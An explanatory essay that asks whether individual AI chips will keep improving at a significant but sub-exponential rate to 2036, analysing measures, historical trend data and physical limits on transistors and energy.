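# Whether individual AI chips will keep improving at a significant but sub-exponential rate over the next decade

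## What the claim says and how to state it exactly

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built or used for the parallel arithmetic in AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from computer graphics chips, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). These chips have improved quickly for more than a decade, and forecasts of AI progress often depend partly on whether they will keep improving. For example, the essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022) has a section on the physical limits of computing hardware. One forecast is that individual AI chips will keep improving at a significant but sub-exponential rate over the next ten years, as long as someone has an economic reason to pay for better hardware. This means that each new chip will be markedly better than the last, but the yearly percentage gain will shrink.

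The forecast concerns individual chips. The world's total computing power can grow much faster than chips improve, because companies also buy more of them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that keeps databases of AI hardware, the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, through both rising production and better chips. A slowdown in the improvement of individual chips could go unnoticed in that combined figure.

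Manufacturers have also made individual chips harder to assess on their own by designing and advertising whole systems. NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin, its 2026 generation of chips, says the company treats the data centre, rather than a single server, as the unit of compute. Its product page advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model handles) per megawatt from a rack of Rubin chips as from a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. That figure combines improvements in chips, networking and software, but the forecast covers only the chips.

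"Sub-exponential" rules out a constant yearly percentage gain. "Significant" rules out a standstill, but there is no agreed minimum yearly gain that counts as significant.

Under the economic condition, a stall in chip performance would not count against the forecast if buyers lost interest in AI and chip companies cut their research. A defender could then blame any stall on weak demand, so the condition is meaningful only if one can check it separately from chip performance, for instance by looking at what companies spend. The condition clearly holds for now. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

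### What an AI chip does

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. One grid holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and another holds the data passing through the model. The chip fetches both from memory, multiplies pairs of entries, adds up the products and writes the results back. Nvidia's chips do this mainly in units called tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies two small grids in a single instruction, whereas an ordinary arithmetic unit works element by element. According to Nvidia, its 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip has 640 tensor cores working in parallel.

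The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers produces a million results, each of which takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, for a total of about two billion operations. The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page. At that speed, it would finish the grid multiplication in about two millionths of a second.

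In practice it would take longer, because the peak figure assumes every arithmetic unit is always busy. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or other chips. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk estimated that chips in training runs spend, at best, 30% to 75% of the time computing.

A number format, or precision, is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number, for example 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but lets the chip do more operations per second. Epoch AI writes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed.

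A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the unit that a customer buys as a chip, and it may hold several dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Blackwell Ultra package contains two large dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM, and the two dies appear to software as one processor.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes have names such as 3 nm and 2 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), but these names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor, the tiny switch that circuits are built from. Features of ordinary transistors can still be tens of nanometres across, according to Asterisk.

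Two ratios matter to buyers. Price-performance is performance per dollar of purchase price. Energy efficiency is operations per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule per second.

### Exponential and sub-exponential growth

Let P(t) be the performance of the best chip on sale at time t, by some chosen measure. The relative growth rate is the proportional gain per unit of time:

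g(t) = d ln P / dt

If performance rises by 36% a year, the growth rate g is ln 1.36, or about 0.31 per year. Growth is exponential when g is constant, which makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. If g falls over time, growth is sub-exponential and the line bends downwards, though it may keep rising.

Growth is exponential if its yearly rate, g, stays constant, whether that rate is high or low. A chip that improved by 5% every year would be on an exponential path, yet after ten years it would be only 1.6 times as good as at the start. A chip whose yearly gain began at 36% and then shrank could easily improve more than that over the decade while being sub-exponential throughout. So evidence that chips improve more slowly now than in the 1990s does not by itself show that growth is sub-exponential today, because the rate must also still be falling.

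Mathematicians also use the word in a stricter sense, for a quantity that eventually falls behind every exponential curve, however slow. In symbols, P(t)/e^(εt) tends to zero for every positive ε. If g fell from 0.31 to 0.10 over fifteen years and then stayed there, the line would bend downwards for those fifteen years, but the growth would fail the stricter test because it would settle into an exponential of about 10.5% a year. The stricter test concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, so no ten-year record could show whether growth meets it. The falling rate is therefore the relevant sense for a forecast that ends in 2036.

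Manufacturers release chips every year or two, so P(t) rises in steps and stays flat between releases. A single disappointing or excellent generation is not enough to show that g has fallen or recovered, so an estimate of g has to average over several releases.

### Four paths from 2026 to 2036

The four paths below are illustrations, not predictions. Each sets the performance of the best chip of 2026 to 1. The linear path gains 36% in its first year, and the other three start with g at ln 1.36. This pace is within the range Epoch AI reports for different measures of past progress, from about 1.3x a year per dollar to 1.6x a year per chip.

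| Path | Rule | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 | Gain in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate | 1.36x every year | 2.5 | 4.7 | 22 | 36% |
| Slowing | g halves every five years | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9% |
| Linear | 0.36 added every year | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8% |
| Plateau | 1.36x a year for four years, then flat | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0% |

The slowing path takes a little calculus. If g starts at g₀ and halves every five years, then g(t) = g₀ · 2^(−t/5), and adding up the growth from the start gives

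ln P(t) = g₀ · (5 / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−t/5))

With g₀ = 0.3075, the right-hand side comes to 1.66 after ten years, and e^1.66 is about 5.3. If the rate keeps halving on schedule, the last bracket approaches 1 as t grows, and P approaches a ceiling of e^2.22, or about 9.2. The linear path has no ceiling, although its g also falls because each year's 0.36 is a smaller share of a larger total. It trails the slowing path in 2036 and would overtake it around 2045. The forecast doesn't specify which of these shapes the decline should follow, and over ten years the difference is small.

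By 2036 the constant-rate path is about four times as high as the slowing path, but early on the two are hard to tell apart. After three years the values are about 2.5 and 2.1, a gap of 18%, which is between six and seven months of progress at 36% a year. If a manufacturer shipped one important chip half a year late, an observer in 2029 could mistake the constant-rate path for the slowing one. By 2031 the gap is about 50%, which a late release would not so easily explain. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay that compares two steeper curves, makes the related point that predictions for the end of the decade differ wildly depending on which curve one extends from the same history.

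The plateau path is a hard case for the forecast's wording. It counts as sub-exponential, even in the stricter sense, because its g drops from 0.31 to zero all at once. Its total gain of 3.4x is also not far below the linear path's 4.6x. But it doesn't count as "significant" improvement, because chips stop improving in the last few years. A chip bought in 2036 would be about 33% better than one from 2033 on the slowing path and 31% better on the linear path. On the plateau path it would be no better, so a buyer would have no reason to replace working hardware.

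### How the answer depends on the measure

Performance can be measured in several ways, and these can give very different rates of improvement for the same chips.

The step from Hopper, the generation of the H100, to Blackwell Ultra shows how large the differences are. NVIDIA puts the gain at 7.5x, from 2 to 15 quadrillion FLOP/s, which is the product of three factors. The package went from one die to two, which contributes 2x. The comparison also switches from 8-bit numbers on Hopper to 4-bit numbers on Blackwell Ultra, which contributes another 3x. The remaining 1.25x comes from each die becoming faster at 8-bit arithmetic, so the same amount of silicon improved by only 25% at the same task.

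These factors multiply together, so their relative growth rates add. The growth rate for the whole package is the sum of the rates for the number of dies, speed per die at a fixed format, and changes of format. In the Blackwell Ultra example, the change of format accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain, the second die for 34% and the faster die for 11%. If one factor stops growing, overall growth can become sub-exponential even while the others keep growing at a constant rate.

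The choice of number format makes the largest difference. The next table compares the H100 with Rubin, using NVIDIA's H100 data sheet and published Rubin specifications. The first two rows cover ordinary arithmetic units, and the rest cover tensor cores.

| Number format | H100 (2022), trillion FLOP/s | Rubin (2026), trillion FLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 33 | 0.97x |
| 32-bit | 67 | 130 | 1.9x |
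| 16-bit | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0x |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8x |
| 8-bit on the H100, 4-bit on Rubin | 1,979 | 35,000 | 18x |

Over the same four years, Nvidia's leading chip either made no progress or became about 18 times as fast, depending on which row is used. The 64-bit row matters mostly for scientific simulation, and Nvidia says it now gets much of its 64-bit speed by running several passes on lower-precision units. The lower rows matter for AI, but even there the gain measured at a fixed 16 bits is half the gain measured at a fixed 8 bits.

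Published figures can also mislead because of sparsity. If a model contains enough zeros in the right pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them, and manufacturers quote a higher "sparse" figure that counts the skipped work. On the H100, the sparse figures are exactly twice the dense ones. For 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia lists Blackwell at 10 quadrillion FLOP/s dense and 20 sparse, and Rubin at 35 dense and 50 sparse. The improvement is 3.5x on the dense figures and 2.5x on the sparse ones. The 5x that Nvidia gives for inference (running a finished model) compares Rubin's sparse figure with Blackwell's dense one.

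Whether to count packages or dies is partly a matter of labels. Lockwood, who publishes notes on data-centre hardware, records that in 2025 Nvidia announced a switch to counting dies, under which a Rubin rack with 72 two-die packages would have been called NVL144. At the CES trade show in 2026, the company was calling it NVL72 again. Per-package figures include the gains from fitting more dies into a package, which per-die figures leave out. Die size is also an imperfect measure of technology. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that manufacturers choose die sizes for market reasons, and that transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) is a better guide to the underlying technical trend.

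The rate of improvement is different again when measured per watt or per dollar. Hopper draws up to 700 watts and Blackwell Ultra up to 1,400, so the 2.5x gain in 8-bit speed per package is only 1.25x per watt. Blackwell Ultra is a little less efficient at 8-bit work than plain Blackwell, which reaches the same 8-bit peak on 1,200 watts.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2016 P100, priced at $5,700, with the H100, priced at $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies a gain of roughly a hundredfold per chip. Accounting for price can even reverse the conclusion about whether progress continues. Asterisk noted in 2023 that the density of the best available transistors was still growing exponentially, while density at the lowest price per transistor had stagnated more than a decade earlier.

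The most natural measure of an individual chip's performance is peak dense FLOP/s per package at a fixed number format, since customers buy and install whole packages. Price and power should be tracked too, because a manufacturer can always raise FLOP/s per package by selling a larger package that uses more power. The forecast can then be stated so that evidence could refute it. While spending on AI chips and their development continues, the average growth rate should be lower from 2031 to 2036 than from 2026 to 2031, but still clearly positive. "Clearly positive" could mean at least 5% a year, which the slowing and linear paths exceed, at about 12% and 10%, and the plateau path does not.

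Measuring chips at a fixed number format makes this a harder test for the forecast. Epoch AI sees little or no room for AI formats to shrink below today's 8 or 4 bits, so improvement will probably slow soon on any measure that counts each move to a smaller format, whatever happens to transistors. At a fixed format, any slowdown has to come from the silicon, the design or the package.

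## How fast chips have improved so far

### From Moore's law to parallel chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years, partly because he thought engineers had little left to gain from cleverer layouts. This slower rate, equivalent to 41% growth a year, is the familiar form of Moore's law.

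Moore counted components, not speed. The link between the two came from Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM, who worked out in 1974 what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose every length and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance also falls by 1.4, V² falls by about 2, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power therefore halves, and so does its area, so each square millimetre of silicon uses the same power as before. This is Dennard scaling. Each generation gave designers twice as many transistors in the same space, each 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat.

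Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because voltage stopped falling. Running a transistor at a lower voltage requires a lower switching threshold, and each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold raises the current it leaks when off roughly tenfold. Manufacturers therefore kept the supply near one volt. At a fixed voltage, a transistor shrunk to half the area and run correspondingly faster uses the same power as before, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. To avoid this, designers stopped raising clock speeds, and desktop processors stayed at around 3 to 4 billion cycles a second for years.

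As transistors kept shrinking, designers used the extra ones that fit on a chip to add parallel arithmetic units. Many ordinary programs gain little from this because each step depends on the one before, but multiplying grids of numbers becomes much faster because the chip can calculate each entry of the result independently. Graphics chips already had this parallel design, and from 2007 Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers use them for general calculation.

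### Speed per chip

Epoch AI's database covers more than 180 AI accelerators, both chips used to train notable models and others clearly built for AI. Epoch AI takes their speeds from data sheets. It finds that performance in 16-bit operations has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that the 32-bit trend is similar. It gives no uncertainty interval for the 16-bit figure.

The 16-bit series also mixes two kinds of arithmetic. It lists the H100 at the speed of its ordinary arithmetic units, 130 trillion FLOP/s, but lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at its tensor-core speed, 2,200 trillion FLOP/s. The B200 therefore appears to be 17x as fast as the H100, when its tensor cores are only 2.2x as fast. This makes the recent end of the series too steep.

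The 32-bit trend is more certain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) fitted it to 45 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and found a doubling time of 2.3 years. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the chips. The middle 90% of the doubling times ran from 2.1 to 2.6 years, or growth of 31% to 39% a year.

Counting newer number formats and tensor cores raises the rate to roughly 1.6x a year per chip since 2015, according to Epoch AI, which again gives no uncertainty interval. Over ten years, that rate gives a factor of 110, about five times the constant-rate path's total. Much of the difference came from moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, a change that chip designers could make only once. In the 2023 data, the 16-bit arithmetic ran on average about eight times as fast as the 32-bit arithmetic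 on the same chip, a gain equal to about seven years of progress at the usual pace.

Nvidia's Rubin is ahead of both trends. Nvidia says it is in full production and lists preliminary speeds in a June 2026 data sheet. Between the H100's release in September 2022 and that data sheet, speed per package rose about 44% a year at 16 bits and 78% a year at 8 bits.

### Energy efficiency

The usual figure for energy efficiency, a gain of 40% a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt. Blackwell chips had not yet shipped, and the most efficient chip was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion.

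The Epoch AI overview of November 2026 repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies growth of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, doubling would take about 2.1 years. The lower rate is closer to the 2023 report's result for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 3.0 years, or 26% a year, with a range of 23% to 29%. It is also closer to the overview's own example, in which the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, an improvement of about 33% a year.

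Rubin's efficiency gain over the H100 depends almost entirely on the number format. In one of its system comparisons, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU, against 700 for the H100. On that assumption, efficiency has risen by only 13% a year at 16 bits but by 39% a year at 8 bits. A rate of 40% a year therefore still describes the newest chips if their users move to smaller formats; otherwise it is about three times too high.

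### Price-performance

The most recent estimate of performance per dollar uses sales. Epoch AI combines quarterly sales, prices and speeds for 24 chips and calculates, for each quarter Q,

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on it. A chip with high performance per dollar that hardly anyone buys barely affects the average. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, and $1.6 billion on Google's TPU v6e, so the GB300 had about twenty times the weight.

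Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Halving the bits therefore raises a chip's score only if its speed more than doubles. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so its score is 50% higher at 4 bits.

By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

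Growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Hopper chips made up most of the spending, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. In the sales table, the H100 offered only about a quarter more performance per dollar in 2023 than the older A100, so its higher price offset much of its extra speed. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in volume, offered nearly twice as much per dollar as the H100. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell accounted for 79% of spending and average price-performance had almost levelled off again. The twelve quarters cover little more than one change of chip generation, so the interval of 36% to 66% probably understates how uncertain the long-run rate is.

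Epoch AI also measures prices differently for different companies' chips. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outsiders in this period, so it uses what each paid its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips it uses the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. This is partly why the TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If spending moved towards chips like the TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved. So far the effect is small. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 would lower the average for late 2025 by about 6%, although other TPUs would remain in the data.

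In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The P100 ran 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 300 trillion, and the GB300 runs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives about 60,000 trillion. If both chips were compared on 16-bit operations, the gain would be about 130 times.

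A 37-fold improvement over the nine years between the two chips is about 47% a year, almost the same as the rate since 2023. The two rates may be close partly because the comparison starts with the P100, the last of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips without tensor cores. The V100 followed about a year later and was around six times as fast at 16 bits. Performance has grown by 76% a year since the P100, but by about 52% a year since the V100.

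NVIDIA lists no price for Rubin in its data sheet. Rubin scores 2.3 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch AI's performance measure, so it will offer more performance per dollar if it costs less than 2.3 times as much. If it arrives a year after the GB300, it can cost up to about 1.6 times as much and still match the trend of 49% growth in performance per dollar a year.

### Why published rates differ

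The estimates with published ranges look inconsistent at first. The table shows Epoch AI's doubling times converted into yearly gains. The ranges are 95% intervals for the 2022 study and 90% intervals for the others.

| Source | Measure | Data | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit speed per dollar, all GPUs | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 29–36% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | The same, best GPU of each month | 57 GPUs | 26% | 22–31% |
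| Epoch AI, 2022 | The same, GPUs common in AI research | 26 GPUs | 40% | 25–57% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 32-bit speed per dollar, AI chips | 33 chips, 2010–2023 | 39% | 27–54% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 32-bit speed per watt, AI chips | 43 chips, 2010–2023 | 26% | 23–29% |
| Epoch AI, sales data | Bit-adjusted speed per dollar, by spending | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | 49% | 36–66% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of chips. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI found faster progress among GPUs common in AI research than among GPUs in general. Its researchers suspected that laboratories had started buying better GPUs, in which case the higher figure would partly reflect changes in what laboratories bought. The difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

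Estimates of cost-effectiveness also vary with how prices are measured. Epoch AI's older method divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Its newer sales-based method excludes the server's cost and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it gave rates of about 20% a year for raw operations and 30% a year for cost-effectiveness, both well below its current figures.

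Other researchers' estimates vary even more. The 2022 study lists earlier estimates of the doubling time for processor price-performance, ranging from 1.5 years (59% growth a year) to 4.4 years (17% a year). One of its sources, a 2019 analysis by Bergal, spans most of that range, with 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a fused form of 16-bit arithmetic. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or about 90% a year. Epoch AI found that rate far too high for GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

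All of these rates use peak speeds, which leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the gap means each unit of peak speed also became more useful for running agents.

### Is the growth rate falling?

People have reported a slowdown before. Grace (2017) compared recent prices with GPU performance figures and a collection of benchmark results, and concluded that computing was becoming ten times cheaper about every twelve years, instead of every four as in previous decades. That would mean annual growth in computing per dollar had fallen from 78% to 21%. She warned that the data were messy and called the conclusion tentative. Epoch AI's later data on 470 GPUs show growth of 33% a year over a period that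 includes the years she studied, and the rate since 2023 is higher still. The methods differ too much to prove that growth recovered, but a forecast that extended the 21% rate would have been too low.

The fairest test is to compare chips of one kind at one number format. The table gives 16-bit tensor-core speeds for Nvidia's leading data-centre chips. The data and release dates for the first four come from Epoch AI, and the data for Rubin comes from Nvidia's data sheet.

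| Chip | Release | Trillion FLOP/s | Gain on previous chip | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 120 | | |
| A100 | May 2020 | 310 | 2.6x | 39% |
| H100 | September 2022 | 990 | 3.2x | 64% |
| GB200 | June 2024 | 2,500 | 2.5x | 72% |
| Rubin | mid-2026 | 4,000 | 1.6x | 25% |

At 16 bits, the step from Blackwell to Rubin is the slowest, as the forecast predicts. But it is the fastest recent step at 8 bits, with a gain of 3.5x, compared with 2.5x from the H100 to Blackwell. Nvidia appears to have given more of Rubin's silicon to smaller number formats, so the weak 16-bit figure probably reflects a design choice more than a technical limit.

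The rates in the table also depend on the release dates used. Epoch AI dates the GB200 to June 2024, but its sales data show the first sales in the fourth quarter of that year. Moving the date to November 2024 lowers the second-to-last rate from 72% to 54% and raises the last from 25% to 34%.

A longer record doesn't settle the question either, because the trend depends on where the record is split. From the K20X of 2012 to Rubin, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic grew by 24% a year up to the A100 and 37% a year after it. Splitting the same period at the H100 instead shows growth slowing from 33% a year to 19%.

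Fitting a curve to all five chips in the table avoids choosing a dividing point. A straight line on a logarithmic scale gives average growth of 51% a year, and the chips typically lie about 20% above or below it. The GB200 is 28% above the line and Rubin is 13% below. If the line is allowed to bend, the best estimate is that g, the relative growth rate, falls by 0.003 a year, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.025. On the slowing path, where g halves every five years, it falls by an average of 0.023 a year over the decade. The data for these five chips are therefore consistent both with no slowdown and with one as large as the slowing path's.

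Because of the same scatter, an observer in 2036 could easily miss a real slowdown or mistake chance variation for one. On the slowing path, g averages 0.22 from 2026 to 2031 and 0.11 from 2031 to 2036. If the observer calculates both averages from the leading chips of 2026, 2031 and 2036, and each chip is typically 20% off the trend, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.10.

Using every generation in between would make a slowdown easier to detect, but still not within ten years. If a new generation came out every two years, the bend in the slowing path would not reach twice its standard error until the eighth chip, counting Rubin as the first, in about 2040. With yearly releases, this would take about twelve years instead of fourteen.

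A quicker test is to extend the 2017 to 2026 line and check whether new chips fall clearly below it. If g starts halving every five years now, they should do so after three or four generations, in roughly 2032 to 2034. These estimates depend on a scatter measured from only five chips, and on Nvidia not shifting its silicon between formats again.

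## The view that improvement will stop within about a decade

The record up to 2026 is too short to show whether growth is slowing, so people who expect it to stop argue mostly from physical and design limits. Transistors cannot become smaller than atoms, and physics sets a minimum on the energy circuits use. Designers can also gain only once from switching from general-purpose to specialised hardware.

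Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the argument about specialisation when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. He attributed most of the improvement in machine-learning hardware to reorganising chips for parallel work, not to denser transistors. In his analogy, a power station runs a giant torch, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the torch would bring an enormous gain, but only once. He expected the methods behind recent AI progress, including the hardware, to stagnate within ten years if they had not already done so.

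Nvidia's record since then partly supports him. 16-bit speed rose fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, but half of that gain came from adding a second die. Each die became about twice as fast in a little under four years, or 21% a year. That rate is below the long-run trend but well above zero.

### Epoch AI's plateau model

The most detailed forecast of a plateau is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), which draws on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers started with 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed and kept two: the number of cores (parallel processing units) and the size of the transistors. Their fitted equation is

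log₁₀ P = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀ N − 0.40 · log₁₀ S

where P is the peak speed of the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units, N the number of cores and S the transistor size in nanometres. Doubling the cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the transistor size makes it about 1.3 times as fast. The equation accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

The researchers then extended the historical trends in both features, under which a typical GPU becomes about 34% faster each year, until the trends reached two limits. They set the lowest possible limit on transistor size at 0.7 nm, which is close to the size of a silicon atom and matches the width of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020. Transistors might stop shrinking before then because of heat or electrons tunneling through very thin barriers, so the researchers drew the limit at random from a distribution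 with a median of 1.5 nm.

Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given size can hold more cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU used for machine learning was about 2.4 million. The model's minimum is centred on roughly 1.35 million. If core counts kept growing at their historical 29% a year, transistors per core would fall from 2.4 million to that minimum in a little over two years.

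In 1,000 simulated futures for the fastest GPUs, transistors stopped shrinking at a median date of about 2030, and cores reached their minimum size in about 2033. Speed then stayed constant, much as in the plateau path. The plateau began between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second).

The plateau is an assumption of the model, because neither of its two features can improve any further. Epoch AI lists several things it left out that could raise the ceiling, including three-dimensional circuits and different kinds of computer. Designers might also use fewer transistors per core than the historical minimum once they had no other way to improve chips. Other omissions could make the plateau come sooner, since research budgets cannot keep growing exponentially and AI software might not divide its work efficiently among many more cores.

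The dates also depend on which GPUs the researchers extrapolate. If they use the median GPU instead of the fastest, GPUs reach the two limits in about 2034 and 2039, and the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They trust the projection for the fastest GPUs more, because ordinary GPUs can still catch up with the best. Both projections use the same physical limits, so the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the slope of the trend.

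A more serious weakness is that the "transistor size" in the data is the name of the process node. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is only a proxy, though it found a strong correlation with the smallest dimension of real transistors. A future "1.4 nm" node would, by name, already have passed the model's median limit, yet neighbouring transistor gates on a 3 nm process are about 48 nm apart. The model could therefore predict an end to shrinking while manufacturers still had room to pack transistors more closely.

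### The predicted ceiling and current chips

Several chips are already within the model's range for the ceiling. The speeds below are for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, as in the model. They come from Epoch AI's hardware database, except Rubin's, which comes from Nvidia.

| Chip | Release | Trillion FLOP/s | Growth left before 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | August 2022 | 260 | 3.8x |
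| Nvidia H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 15x |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 160 | 6x |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 80 | 13x |
| Nvidia Rubin | mid-2026 | 130 | 8x |

Before Epoch AI published its forecast, the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, was already 2.6 times as fast as the bottom of the forecast range, so a ceiling below 260 trillion is wrong. A ceiling at the top of the range, 1,000 trillion, is still possible. If Rubin's successors improved by 36% a year, they would reach that level in about 2033, so observers will be able to test this ceiling within the decade.

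If the upper end of Epoch AI's range is correct, it would rule out continued exponential growth at 36% a year, but not the slowing growth that the forecast predicts. On the slowing path, a successor to Rubin would reach about 690 trillion FLOP/s in 2036, which is below the ceiling, while constant growth would take it to about 2,800 trillion.

The comparison looks more favorable to the plateau view when measured per die. Rubin's 130 trillion comes from two dies, or 65 trillion each, which is slightly less than the H100's single die delivered in 2022. By the model's own measure, Nvidia's performance per die has not improved in four years.

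Nvidia's priorities probably explain this better than a physical barrier does, since the 16-bit speed of its tensor cores doubled per die over the same period. Blackwell Ultra's tensor cores also reach 1,200 trillion FLOP/s in a 19-bit format that can replace 32-bit numbers in AI work. That exceeds the model's ceiling but doesn't refute the model, which excludes tensor cores. The units the model covers now do little of the computation in AI, so a plateau in their speed would be weak evidence of a plateau in AI performance.

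### How much energy computing must use

The case from energy starts with a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Ordinary circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and if the output is 0, nobody can work out what both inputs were.

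At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or roughly 250 million times as much. But conventional chips can't close most of that gap, because an operation involves many transistors and wires, and each has to work reliably.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of the gap engineers could close. (CMOS is the standard type of silicon circuit.) Heat would cause constant errors in a transistor running at Landauer's limit, and they estimate that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Each operation also requires many switches. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at any one time. They therefore estimate that one operation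 takes at least 30 switches, and up to 3,000 if the surrounding control circuits are as elaborate as in today's GPUs.

Chips also spend energy moving bits. To send a signal, a circuit has to charge a wire, and the energy this takes per operation is

energy = C · L · N · V²

where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L the average length of wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but C hardly changes as wires shrink, and it has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Wires have therefore come to use a growing share of a chip's energy.

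Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across a chip uses 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, which is why chips are designed to reuse each number many times after fetching it.

Lowering the voltage would help a great deal, because energy use falls with the square of the voltage. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. But at that voltage, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. The researchers assume the minimum voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

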